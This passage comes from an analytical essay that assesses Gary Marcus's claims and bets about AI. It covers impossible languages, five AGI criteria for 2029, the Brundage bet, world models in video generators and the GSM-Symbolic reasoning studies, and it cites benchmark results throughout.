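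Chomsky and colleagues also made a more testable claim, that language models cannot distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones, and that they learn both "with equal facility". Chomsky thinks grammar works on nested phrases, so he holds that its rules never depend on counting words. On this view, a child could not acquire a language in the normal way if it put a marker exactly four words after each verb.

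Kallini and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions of it, including one with that four-word rule and others with shuffled words. They compared the models' perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability a model gives to the i-th of N words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The models trained on ordinary English reached lower perplexity in fewer training steps, so they did not learn all the languages equally easily.

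Later studies disagree about how far this result extends. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) applied the method to more languages and found that models learned the altered versions about as well as the real ones, and sometimes better. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objected that the hardest language in the original study consisted of randomly shuffled words, which would be difficult for any learner. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported new experiments whose results agree with those of Kallini and colleagues. The claim that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well is too strong as a general statement, since randomness does make a language harder for them. But no one has shown that they consistently learn the languages humans can learn more easily than the ones humans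 can't, which is Chomsky's main concern.

Marcus defended the essay in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, though he admitted that it was overwritten and relied on anecdotes. Hinton had objected that ChatGPT's occasional misunderstandings do not prove that it never understands. Marcus replied that its correct answers don't prove understanding either, since a broken clock is right twice a day. Chomsky then emailed Marcus that the flaw was "a matter of principle, irremediable", and that better performance on human languages would only expose it more clearly. The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi draws the opposite conclusion in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), arguing that the models' success undermines strong claims that language is innate. Chomsky's objection is about whether language models can explain human language, so it does not predict which tasks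 they will fail.

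## The 2022 bet on five AGI criteria for 2029

Seven months before his forecasts about GPT-4, Marcus made one with a deadline and criteria for judging it. At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that it would not arrive by then, and named five tasks to decide the result. Musk never replied, so there was no bet. But forecasting sites adopted the tasks, and four of the five were included in a bet Marcus made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024.

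### The offer to Musk

Few experts would have defended Musk's date at the time. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) doubted that any serious person in the field, apart from investors, would agree with him. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus pointed out that Musk had said in 2015 that self-driving cars were two years away, and had said much the same every year since. AI still handled unusual situations badly, a weakness Marcus had described in his essay about the wall, and a few weeks earlier a Tesla driving itself to its owner across a mostly empty airport had hit a $3 million jet. Marcus thought seven years might be too short to invent the missing tools and turn them into products. He also guaranteed, correctly, that Tesla would not ship a "level 5" car, one that can drive itself anywhere a person could,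 in 2022 or 2023.

Marcus defined AGI as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who brought the term into its current use, was happy with the definition. The five tasks came from a list that Marcus and Davis had recently drafted for someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them in 2029, because doing only one or two would not show general intelligence. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three, which made the bet harder for Musk but follows from the word "general".

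Within days, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's $100,000, and other experts brought the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet on its website. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) argued that public figures who promote AI should stand by their claims, but Musk still didn't answer. After Musk forecast in 2024 that AI would be smarter than humans by about the end of 2025, Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, and Damion Hankejh, who took Marcus's side, raised it to $10 million. Marcus would have won that bet easily, since he needed only one kind of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI could not.

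The 2029 criteria are harder to judge because most contain a word, such as "reliably" or "arbitrary", that can make the task routine or nearly impossible depending on how strictly it is read.

| Task, in Marcus's words | Strictest fair reading | Loosest fair reading |
|---|---|---|
| "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on" | Any new film, from picture and sound alone, with nothing invented | A mostly correct account of the plot and characters of a typical film |
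| "read a novel and reliably answer questions" | Any new novel, including what the author only implies, with almost no errors | No more errors than an ordinary reader makes, on typical novels |
| "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Any ordinary recipe in any home, at a professional's speed | A few simple meals in several kitchens that are new to the robot |
| "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" | No bugs at all, from a layperson's description, without relying on existing libraries | No more bugs than a competent programmer leaves, with normal use of libraries |
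| "take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" and make them checkable by computer | Every published proof in every field, with no human help | Most new proofs, with people choosing the project and checking the result |

### Films and novels

Marcus had proposed the film test in The New Yorker in 2014. Ten years later, Google showed that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model, given a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton, could find the moment when someone removes a piece of paper from a pocket. Finding an object is much easier than working out why a character lies to a friend. The model also received only one frame per second, so it could have missed a glance that explains a joke. The film dates from 1924, so the model could also have learned the plot from reviews.

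The criterion about novels has the same problem. A commenter on *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, saw no reason why a chatbot trained on study guides could not explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands. Marcus's 2022 wording does not rule out answers learned from study guides, though he asked for answers that go "beyond the literal text".

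Marzena Karpinska and colleagues avoided most of the problem in 2024 by using 67 recently published novels. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false, and a model had to judge both correctly to score. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and the best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8%. That was far from reliable, but GPT-4o is long obsolete. In January 2025, forecasters put the chance that AI would meet the novel criterion before 2030 at 99%, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

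Both criteria need a human baseline, because readers disagree about motives and irony. In a good test, one group of people would write questions about fifty novels and fifty films from the past month. A second group and the model would answer them, and judges would mark the answers without knowing whose they were. If the model made fewer mistakes than the second group, it would be hard to deny that it was reliable. Current models could probably pass the novel half. The film half is less certain, since it also requires following faces, tone of voice and timing.

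### Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen

The cooking task extends a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot has to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's house. Metaculus made Marcus's version measurable. Its terms, which Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces, require a robot to prepare at least twenty proper dishes in at least three kitchens it did not see in training. It gets up to a week to learn where things are. It may take at most 130% of a professional cook's time, and no more than 1% of its dishes may fail.

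The demonstration would have to include more dishes than those minimums. If the robot cooked twenty dishes in each of three kitchens without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of 3/n. To show a rate below 1%, it would need to cook about 300 dishes without a failure.

Handling objects precisely is now a bigger obstacle for robots than working in unfamiliar rooms. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running list of AI milestones, gives results for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which controls humanoid robots and came out in July 2026. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 40% of attempts to seal a ziplock bag and 36% of attempts to screw in a bulb. If a robot completed each step of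 a ten-step recipe 92% of the time, it would finish the dish 43% of the time (0.92^10). The real figure could be higher because a robot that notices a mistake can often try again, though some mistakes, such as dropping the eggs, can't be undone. For the whole dish to fail less than 1% of the time, each step could fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

In 2022 Marcus told The Next Web that he did not expect truly general-purpose humanoid robots "this decade". In mid-2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave the cooking criterion a 26% chance of being met. Marcus's cooking prediction is the safest of his five, and the only one that depends heavily on hardware.

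### Ten thousand lines of code

Taken literally, Marcus's demand for a bug-free program of 10,000 lines sets a standard that almost no human programmer meets. Testing cannot show that a program of that length has no bugs, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Programmers would have to prove mathematically that the program meets its specification, which took years for seL4, an operating system core of roughly 10,000 lines. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* sensibly required only that the AI's code have no more bugs than a human's version, and allowed the AI to use libraries as much as programmers normally do.

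By that standard, size is no longer a problem. Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of the language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. One engineer, Jarred Sumner, supervised the work and described it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026). Engineer's Codex reported in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months.

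These projects don't meet the criterion, however, because both began with a working program. When it was unclear what the new version should do, the engineers and their AI agents could check what the old one did. Marcus's task begins with a description in ordinary language, which leaves hundreds of such questions open. Expert engineers also supervised both rewrites, while the person giving Marcus's task may be unable to tell good code from bad.

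Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test developed with METR, removes the supervision and the old source code. A model has to rebuild an existing program without internet access, and its output must match the original's exactly, including on tests it has not seen. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of tools of about 16,000 lines for working with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimated that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for dates. On the strictest reading of the criterion, that failure disqualifies them, although most customers would be very happy with the program.

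The models did less well on reliability. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs in MirrorCode had at least one perfect run, and that four more had a run above 99%. This measure credits the best of several attempts, as Alexander's image bet did by allowing ten pictures per prompt. The leading model, Opus 4.7, had an overall solve rate of 56% in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). On Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), in which models rewrite working programs in another language, the best score in late October was about 70%.

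MirrorCode may also be too easy, because its programs are open source and the models have probably seen the originals. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they apparently had, so memory does not explain most of the results. The programs' exact output also specifies the task far more completely than any customer would. Models can also work from written specifications. By early 2026 the best models could complete most programs with 1,000 to 10,000 lines of core logic, but they failed much more often on the hardest programs.

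On the loosest reading, AI has probably met this criterion for ordinary projects. To settle it, fifty people who can't program could each describe software they need, and an AI and a team of professionals could build it separately, asking whatever questions they liked. After several months of use, someone would count the bugs in both versions. A test that starts from an existing program can't measure how well an AI finds out what a non-expert wants, which is the part of the task that Marcus emphasised.

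### Turning published proofs into checkable form

To formalise a proof, someone rewrites it in a language such as Lean, where every definition is explicit and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. Published proofs leave out steps that an expert can supply, so formal versions are usually much longer. Once Lean accepts a proof, the remaining risk is that its formal statement differs from the theorem that mathematicians meant. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is easy to check. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

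aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n above 2, and the formal statement takes a line or two. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra, is much harder to state. It lists 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, and the formal statement is only as good as the definitions of all of them.

AI formalised both theorems in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), the company published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had begun a human-led project to formalise the same theorem, with funding for five years. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents,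 directed by its staff, had formalised the classification in 24 days. The human proof of the classification is about 15,000 pages long.

People chose both theorems and directed both projects, but this is a weak reason to withhold credit because Marcus's criterion does not rule out human help. In their 2024 list of ten tasks, he and Brundage specified "little or no human involvement" for writing books and screenplays and for making discoveries, but not for formalising proofs. One researcher could not have written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so the agents must have done nearly all of the conversion.

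The word "arbitrary" is a better reason to hesitate, because companies choose which theorems to attempt and need not announce their failures. An ordinary journal article is far shorter than the classification, but it may rely on a specialised field whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean. On the other hand, no system could convert every published proof faithfully, because some are wrong. Axiom Math's project exposed errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

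Outsiders don't know the success rate on ordinary papers, which would settle the question. The Xena Project, which promotes formal mathematics, noted in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 came with checkable proof code. That rate would be disappointing if OpenAI had tried to formalise them all, but it means little if OpenAI tried only some. Marcus (2026) complained with good reason in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had not disclosed the failure rate or the procedure.

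The judge of Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* will accept an AI that can convert at least 75% of the proofs posted that year on mathematicians' main preprint server, including the statements of the theorems. Davis, who had framed the original criterion, discussed a different test with the mathematician Daniel Litt for the Brundage bet. An AI would have to convert all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics. The papers could use only theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or ones the AI could reach with limited further reading.

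The second test has easier papers but a much higher pass mark. An AI that converts each paper with probability p passes with probability p^20. If p is 75%, it passes about three times in a thousand, and if p is 95%, it still passes only 36% of the time. An even chance of passing requires p to be about 96.6%. A larger sample with a stated acceptable error rate would be fairer, because one unlucky paper could not decide the result.

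People also disagree about what success would prove. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, exchanged views with Marcus about AI and mathematics in October 2022. Two years earlier, Szegedy had argued that teaching machines to formalise mathematics was a promising route to general AI, and Fortune (2026) credits him with an early warning of an AI "supermathematician". Marcus wrote that OpenAI's results could be a real step toward AGI, or could "just be a clever leveraging of Lean" with no generality. He had chosen formalisation as a sign of AGI, so he can't fairly dismiss success at it as irrelevant. But he had also required two further successes, because a system might be brilliant in one field and poor in others.

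By December 2026, with at least two years left in Marcus's 2022 bet, AI had come close to meeting the loosest readings of the criteria for code and proofs, and could plausibly meet the loosest reading of the one for novels. Marcus would more likely lose than win under those readings, but he would still be ahead on all five criteria under the strictest ones.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there. That December, he and Marcus made a bet on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Each has promised to donate his own stake even if he wins, but to a charity he picks himself.

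At odds of 10 to 1, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 10/11, or about 91%, so Marcus needed only about a 9% chance to justify taking it. He could have accepted the bet even if he expected to lose, and he and Brundage later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Brundage's acceptance of those odds does show that he was very confident. On Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave him only a 17% chance in January 2025, although forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's original five tasks before 2030.

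The deadline accounts for some of that gap, but the tasks themselves are also harder.

| Level, according to Marcus and Brundage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
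| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-level books; write Oscar-level screenplays; make Nobel-level discoveries; formalise arbitrary proofs |

Marcus and Brundage left out cooking and other physical tasks because they did not want progress in hardware to decide the bet. They closed a loophole in the 2022 criteria by barring the AI from using reviews of the films and novels. They also loosened the single-system rule to let developers tailor a system to a task to some degree, though ten completely separate systems will not count.

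A panel of judges will decide whether each task was technically feasible at a modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing power and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has done it. This matters when a task has little commercial value, as formalising twenty ordinary papers probably does.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two of the ten tasks. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out to Marcus that Brundage therefore cannot win unless AI produces a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery. A reader of the original announcement said that the tasks were close to superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

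On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus called the model impressive but said the key question was how robust its new abilities were (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). He hoped to see whether it could make progress on the ten tasks, and added, "No AI to date has succeeded on any, AFAIK" (quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums). He was right that no panel had yet judged an AI successful at any of them. But he wrote this before Axiom Math announced its formalisation of the classification, and the bet depends on what is feasible rather than on what anyone has demonstrated.

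The video game task was already hard to judge that day. ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize organisation, puts a player into an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With that software and at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level. But these games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize warned that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

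Results on commercial games are more mixed. Planned Obsolescence (2026), an AI forecasting blog, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after several months and about 112,000 steps, and that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Neither game is new, so the models' training data probably included guides to both. In the card-based game Slay the Spire, AI agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. These results fall short of Marcus and Brundage's criterion, which specifies "almost any new video game".

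Of the three tasks at the level of major prizes, discovery now looks the most achievable. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. According to the conjecture, a formula built from polynomials never sends two points to the same place if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same nonzero number everywhere. Fortune described a counterexample in which the determinant is −2 everywhere but three different points are sent to the same place. AI has since solved several other famous problems. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt, who in March 2025 had set out to counter exaggerated predictions about AI, conceded a separate bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. The judges will still have to decide whether such results are "paradigm-shifting"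 and how much human involvement is too much.

AI is weaker at the two long writing tasks, books and screenplays. In August 2026, Planned Obsolescence described AI agents' writing as still poor, and several people had told its author that agents could not explain their own mathematical results well enough to write the papers alone. If AI still can't do either writing task at the end of 2027, Brundage can win only if the judges pass it on all eight others. If AI had a 90% chance on each and the results were independent, that would happen only 43% of the time (0.9^8). The real chance could be higher, because a model good enough for most of the tasks will probably be good at the rest.

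## Claims that video generators lack models of the physical world

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a neural network that generates up to a minute of video from a written description. In *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI called scaling such networks a "promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". On its launch page, *Sora* (2024), it added that understanding and simulating the real world would be an important milestone towards AGI.

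Marcus replied the next day in *Sora's Surreal Physics*. He thought the picture quality was spectacular but pointed out physical errors. In one video, a man in a tan shirt walked behind a man in a blue shirt and disappeared. In others, a chair levitated and wolf pups appeared and disappeared. OpenAI had already admitted to such errors, including objects that appeared from nowhere and glass that did not shatter properly. It expected scaling to lead to better simulators, but Marcus wrote that "More data won't solve that problem" and predicted that many of the glitches would be hard to fix.

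Marcus argued that people don't vanish in the training videos, so the errors must come from the way the system reconstructs reality. This doesn't follow, because a network trained on too few examples also makes mistakes that appear nowhere in its data, just as a curve drawn through a few points can bend where there are no points. Either cause could therefore have produced the glitches, and it took experiments to tell them apart.

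### What "world model" means

Before training Sora, OpenAI compressed the training videos and cut them into patches, each covering a small area for a short time. It then added noise to the patches and trained Sora to predict the clean versions. To make a new video, Sora starts from noise and removes it. OpenAI built in no rules about objects or three-dimensional space, and said that Sora's ability to keep them consistent came purely from scale.

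The physics engine in a video game, by contrast, updates an explicit list of objects by fixed rules and then draws the result. Kang, Yue and colleagues, whose 2024 experiments come next, describe a physical scene in much the same way:

zₜ₊₁ ≈ zₜ + δF(zₜ),  Iₜ = R(zₜ).

Here zₜ is the state of the scene at time t, such as the position and velocity of each object. F is the physical law, δ is the time between frames, and R turns the state into the image Iₜ. A viewer sees only the images. There are three separate questions: whether the images look real, whether they obey F in situations unlike the training videos, and whether the network represents anything like z internally.

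People use "world model" in different senses. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) traces the term to cognitive science and control theory. In machine learning it came to mean a learned model of how an environment changes, in which an artificial agent can practise before acting in the real world. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a physical world model as a digital engine that simulates real-world dynamics according to physical laws. Marcus's definition requires a system to have stable internal representations of lasting things and the ability to reason about them, which he had also found missing in GPT-2.

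### Copying the nearest example

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained small networks of the same general type as Sora on simulated videos of balls that rolled, collided or fell. Each network received the first three frames of a video and generated the rest, and a program measured how fast the balls moved.

For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest network in this experiment had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within its training range, close to the measuring program's own error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427. Training on more videos did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized network's was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

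The networks seemed to copy the most similar training video. One that had trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball turn round for no reason. Another, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. It kept the colour rather than the shape in all 1,400 test cases. Marcus's 1997 networks had failed on odd numbers in a similar way.

A second experiment was less favourable to him. Kang and colleagues made scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, and tested the networks on combinations missing from their training data. People judged 67% of the videos physically abnormal when the network had trained on 6 combinations, 18% with 30, and 10% with 60. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew along with the variety, but Kang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to variety. The result still contradicts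 the unqualified claim that more data won't help. It may also matter more in practice, because most everyday scenes are new combinations of familiar things.

In *Sora can't handle the truth*, Marcus wrote that a Sora video of a monkey at a chessboard in a park showed "arguably some generalization", but of the wrong kind, because the chessboard and the position on it were odd.

The networks in both experiments were tiny by commercial standards and were given only simple two-dimensional scenes. The experiments show that this method can lead a network to copy examples instead of learning a general law, but they can't show how often that happens in a generator trained on a vast amount of real footage.

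### The Physics-IQ benchmark

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, tested commercial generators on real events. They filmed 66 experiments, such as a line of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, shooting each twice from three angles for a total of 396 videos. A generator received the first three seconds, or a single frame if it could not take video, and had to produce the next five seconds. Most generators also received a description of the scene that did not give away the outcome. This matters because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out, a generated apple may fall only because the prompt said so.

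The score depends mostly on whether things move in the right places at the right times. One of its four parts is

spatial IoU = |M_real ∩ M_gen| / |M_real ∪ M_gen|,

where M_real and M_gen are the areas in which anything moves in the real and generated videos. Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues defined their average match as a score of 100.

The best generator, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5, and Sora came last of eight with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 86.9% for the easiest generator to spot. Another generator, Runway Gen 3, made a video that looked good but was physically impossible. Given a burning match about to be dipped in water, it made a candle appear and had the match light it.

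Sora's score probably makes it look worse at physics than it was. Sora worked from a single frame, which can't show how fast anything is moving, and VideoPoet's score fell to 20.3 when it too was given only one frame. Sora also often cut to another camera angle, which lowers the score sharply. Motamed and colleagues concluded that realism and physical understanding were uncorrelated, but with only eight generators, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Sora's results do show that a realistic video can get the physics wrong.

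The benchmark is less useful for measuring progress. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of its 198 prompts were unclear or wrong. They also tested Sora 2, which OpenAI released in September 2025. With the original prompts and scoring, it got 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, more than four times Sora's score. When they repeated the test in April 2026, it averaged 12.7. Better prompts, which reduced unwanted camera movement, raised this to 25.3. The model is unlikely to have become that much worse at physics in six months, so the score must depend heavily on other things. On the corrected benchmark, the best of six generators scored about 35.

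### Veo 3 as a problem solver

Google DeepMind's study of its own generator, Veo 3, was much more optimistic. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Veo 3 a picture and an instruction, and examined 18,384 videos of tasks it had not been trained to do. One task was to slide a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of the smallest mazes in at least one of ten tries, while Veo 2, released months earlier, solved 14%.

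Allowing ten tries is generous, as it was in the wager on image generators. By the same formula, a generator that succeeds on only 14% of its tries could reach 78%. Veo 3's abilities were also uneven, and it did worse than chance on visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object.

Wiedemer and colleagues tested physics only informally. They made twelve videos of each situation, such as a stone sinking in water or objects falling on the Earth and the Moon, and judged the results themselves. They took any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo 3 had the ability. This is a reasonable way to find out what a generator can sometimes do, but Marcus had complained that Sora was unreliable, and one good video in twelve would also support that complaint.

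The study is better evidence against his description of Sora as "akin to morphing and splicing". A language model rewrites Veo's prompts before the generator receives them, and it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles in the study. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so Veo 3 apparently learned to solve them by learning to generate video.

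### Generators in 2026

The newest tests measure physical quantities directly. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave six generators 600 prompts in October 2026. For most of the physical scores, it used software to estimate objects' positions, sizes and speeds, and checked the results against physical laws such as conservation of energy. The table gives some scores for videos made from text alone.

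| Generator | Following the prompt | Motion and persistence of objects | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 | 52.2 | 18.7 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 55.3 | 24.8 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 | 51.1 | 22.5 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |

Chen and colleagues set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the videos were right. Comparing the generators is more useful. The best and worst are 37 points apart on following the prompt but only 11 points apart on mechanics, and Wan2.2 did worse on mechanics than its predecessor, Wan2.1.

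That test did not include Sora 2 or Veo 3, but *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in both. On a scale from 0 to 1, Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, while Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. In another test, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, fifteen trained annotators scored eight generators without knowing which had made each video. The Decoder concluded that video generators had not yet become reliable world models.

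Marcus's forecast that many glitches would be hard to remedy has therefore held up well for almost three years, though the videos have become much better in other ways. He was also right that these systems cannot guarantee that their videos obey physical laws. *World Models*, a 2026 survey, also concludes that current generators capture regularities such as things falling down but do not enforce the laws behind them. Most users may not need a guarantee, though, just as language models rarely write ungrammatical sentences despite having no built-in rule against them.

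His claim about data is harder to judge. In December 2024, when OpenAI released Sora to the public with many of the same faults, Marcus wrote in *Sora still appears to have trouble* that the idea of learning physics "purely from sense data is failing". But companies rarely disclose how much data they add or what else they change, so their commercial releases can't show what data alone would do. The best general argument on his side comes from Motamed and colleagues, who point out that a network trained only by observation can't intervene to find out what causes what. But they were optimistic that predicting video could lead to a much better understanding of physics. OpenAI's claim that scaling is a promising path to a general-purpose simulator has no deadline, so the failures so far don't refute it, but nobody has built such a simulator yet.

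Interactive world models, which respond to a user's actions, are closer to the original meaning of "world model". Google DeepMind announced one called Genie 3 in August 2025. A user can move around a generated scene for a few minutes. DeepMind reported that the scene stays largely consistent, with a visual memory of about a minute, although Genie 3 has no explicit three-dimensional map. This is progress on the kind of error that most struck Marcus in Sora's videos, and it did not require built-in objects. But objects that last for only about a minute out of sight don't meet his standard of permanence.

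### Objects inside the network

Marcus made his strongest claim in *No, Sora has not “learned physics”*, where he wrote that "Sora knows only about pixels and image spaces, not objects". His evidence was the videos, which can't settle the question because a network could track every object correctly and draw the scene badly, or reproduce a perfect video from memory without tracking anything. In practice, generators that move objects accurately don't always produce accurate images. *RigidBench* (2026) compared eight generators and found that two versions of Seedance 2.0 moved objects along the most accurate paths but produced the frames that least resembled the reference video.

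A probe is a simple program trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) applied probes to three small, openly available video generators. The probes could tell physically possible videos from impossible ones at least about as well as probes of networks designed to represent video. Probes of the compressed video on which the generators operate did no better than chance, so the generators' own processing had made the information readable.

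*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) recovered physical quantities from the activations. The best results came from reading only the patches at the object, 1–2% of the total, rather than all of them. Some quantities that take several frames to define could be read from a single point in the compressed video.

These findings count against Marcus's claim if he meant it to apply to the method in general. Networks that learn to generate video carry information about objects and how they move. OpenAI has not opened Sora to this kind of study, so it is unknown whether Sora does too. A probe can't show that a network uses the information it contains. To test that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the object's path in the generated video changes to match.

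Marcus's definition of a world model also requires the representation to last while the object is out of sight. If a probe could still locate the man in the tan shirt when he was behind the other man, that would be good evidence that Sora represented him as a lasting object, even if he never reappeared in the video.

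## Studies of fragile reasoning, 2024 and 2025, and their use as vindication

Researchers can test how a language model reasons without looking inside it. One way is to change details of a problem that should make no difference, such as asking for the price of six pears instead of four apples. A model that solves only the original version has probably learned something too closely tied to it. Another way is to keep a puzzle's rules the same, make it bigger one step at a time, and record where accuracy falls. Between September 2024 and June 2025, several studies used these methods, or problems too new for any model to have seen, and found serious weaknesses in the best models. Marcus presented the results as confirmation of what he had argued since the 1990s.

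### Apple's altered school problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is based on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of them, including two small open models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Google's Gemma 2 9B.

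| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

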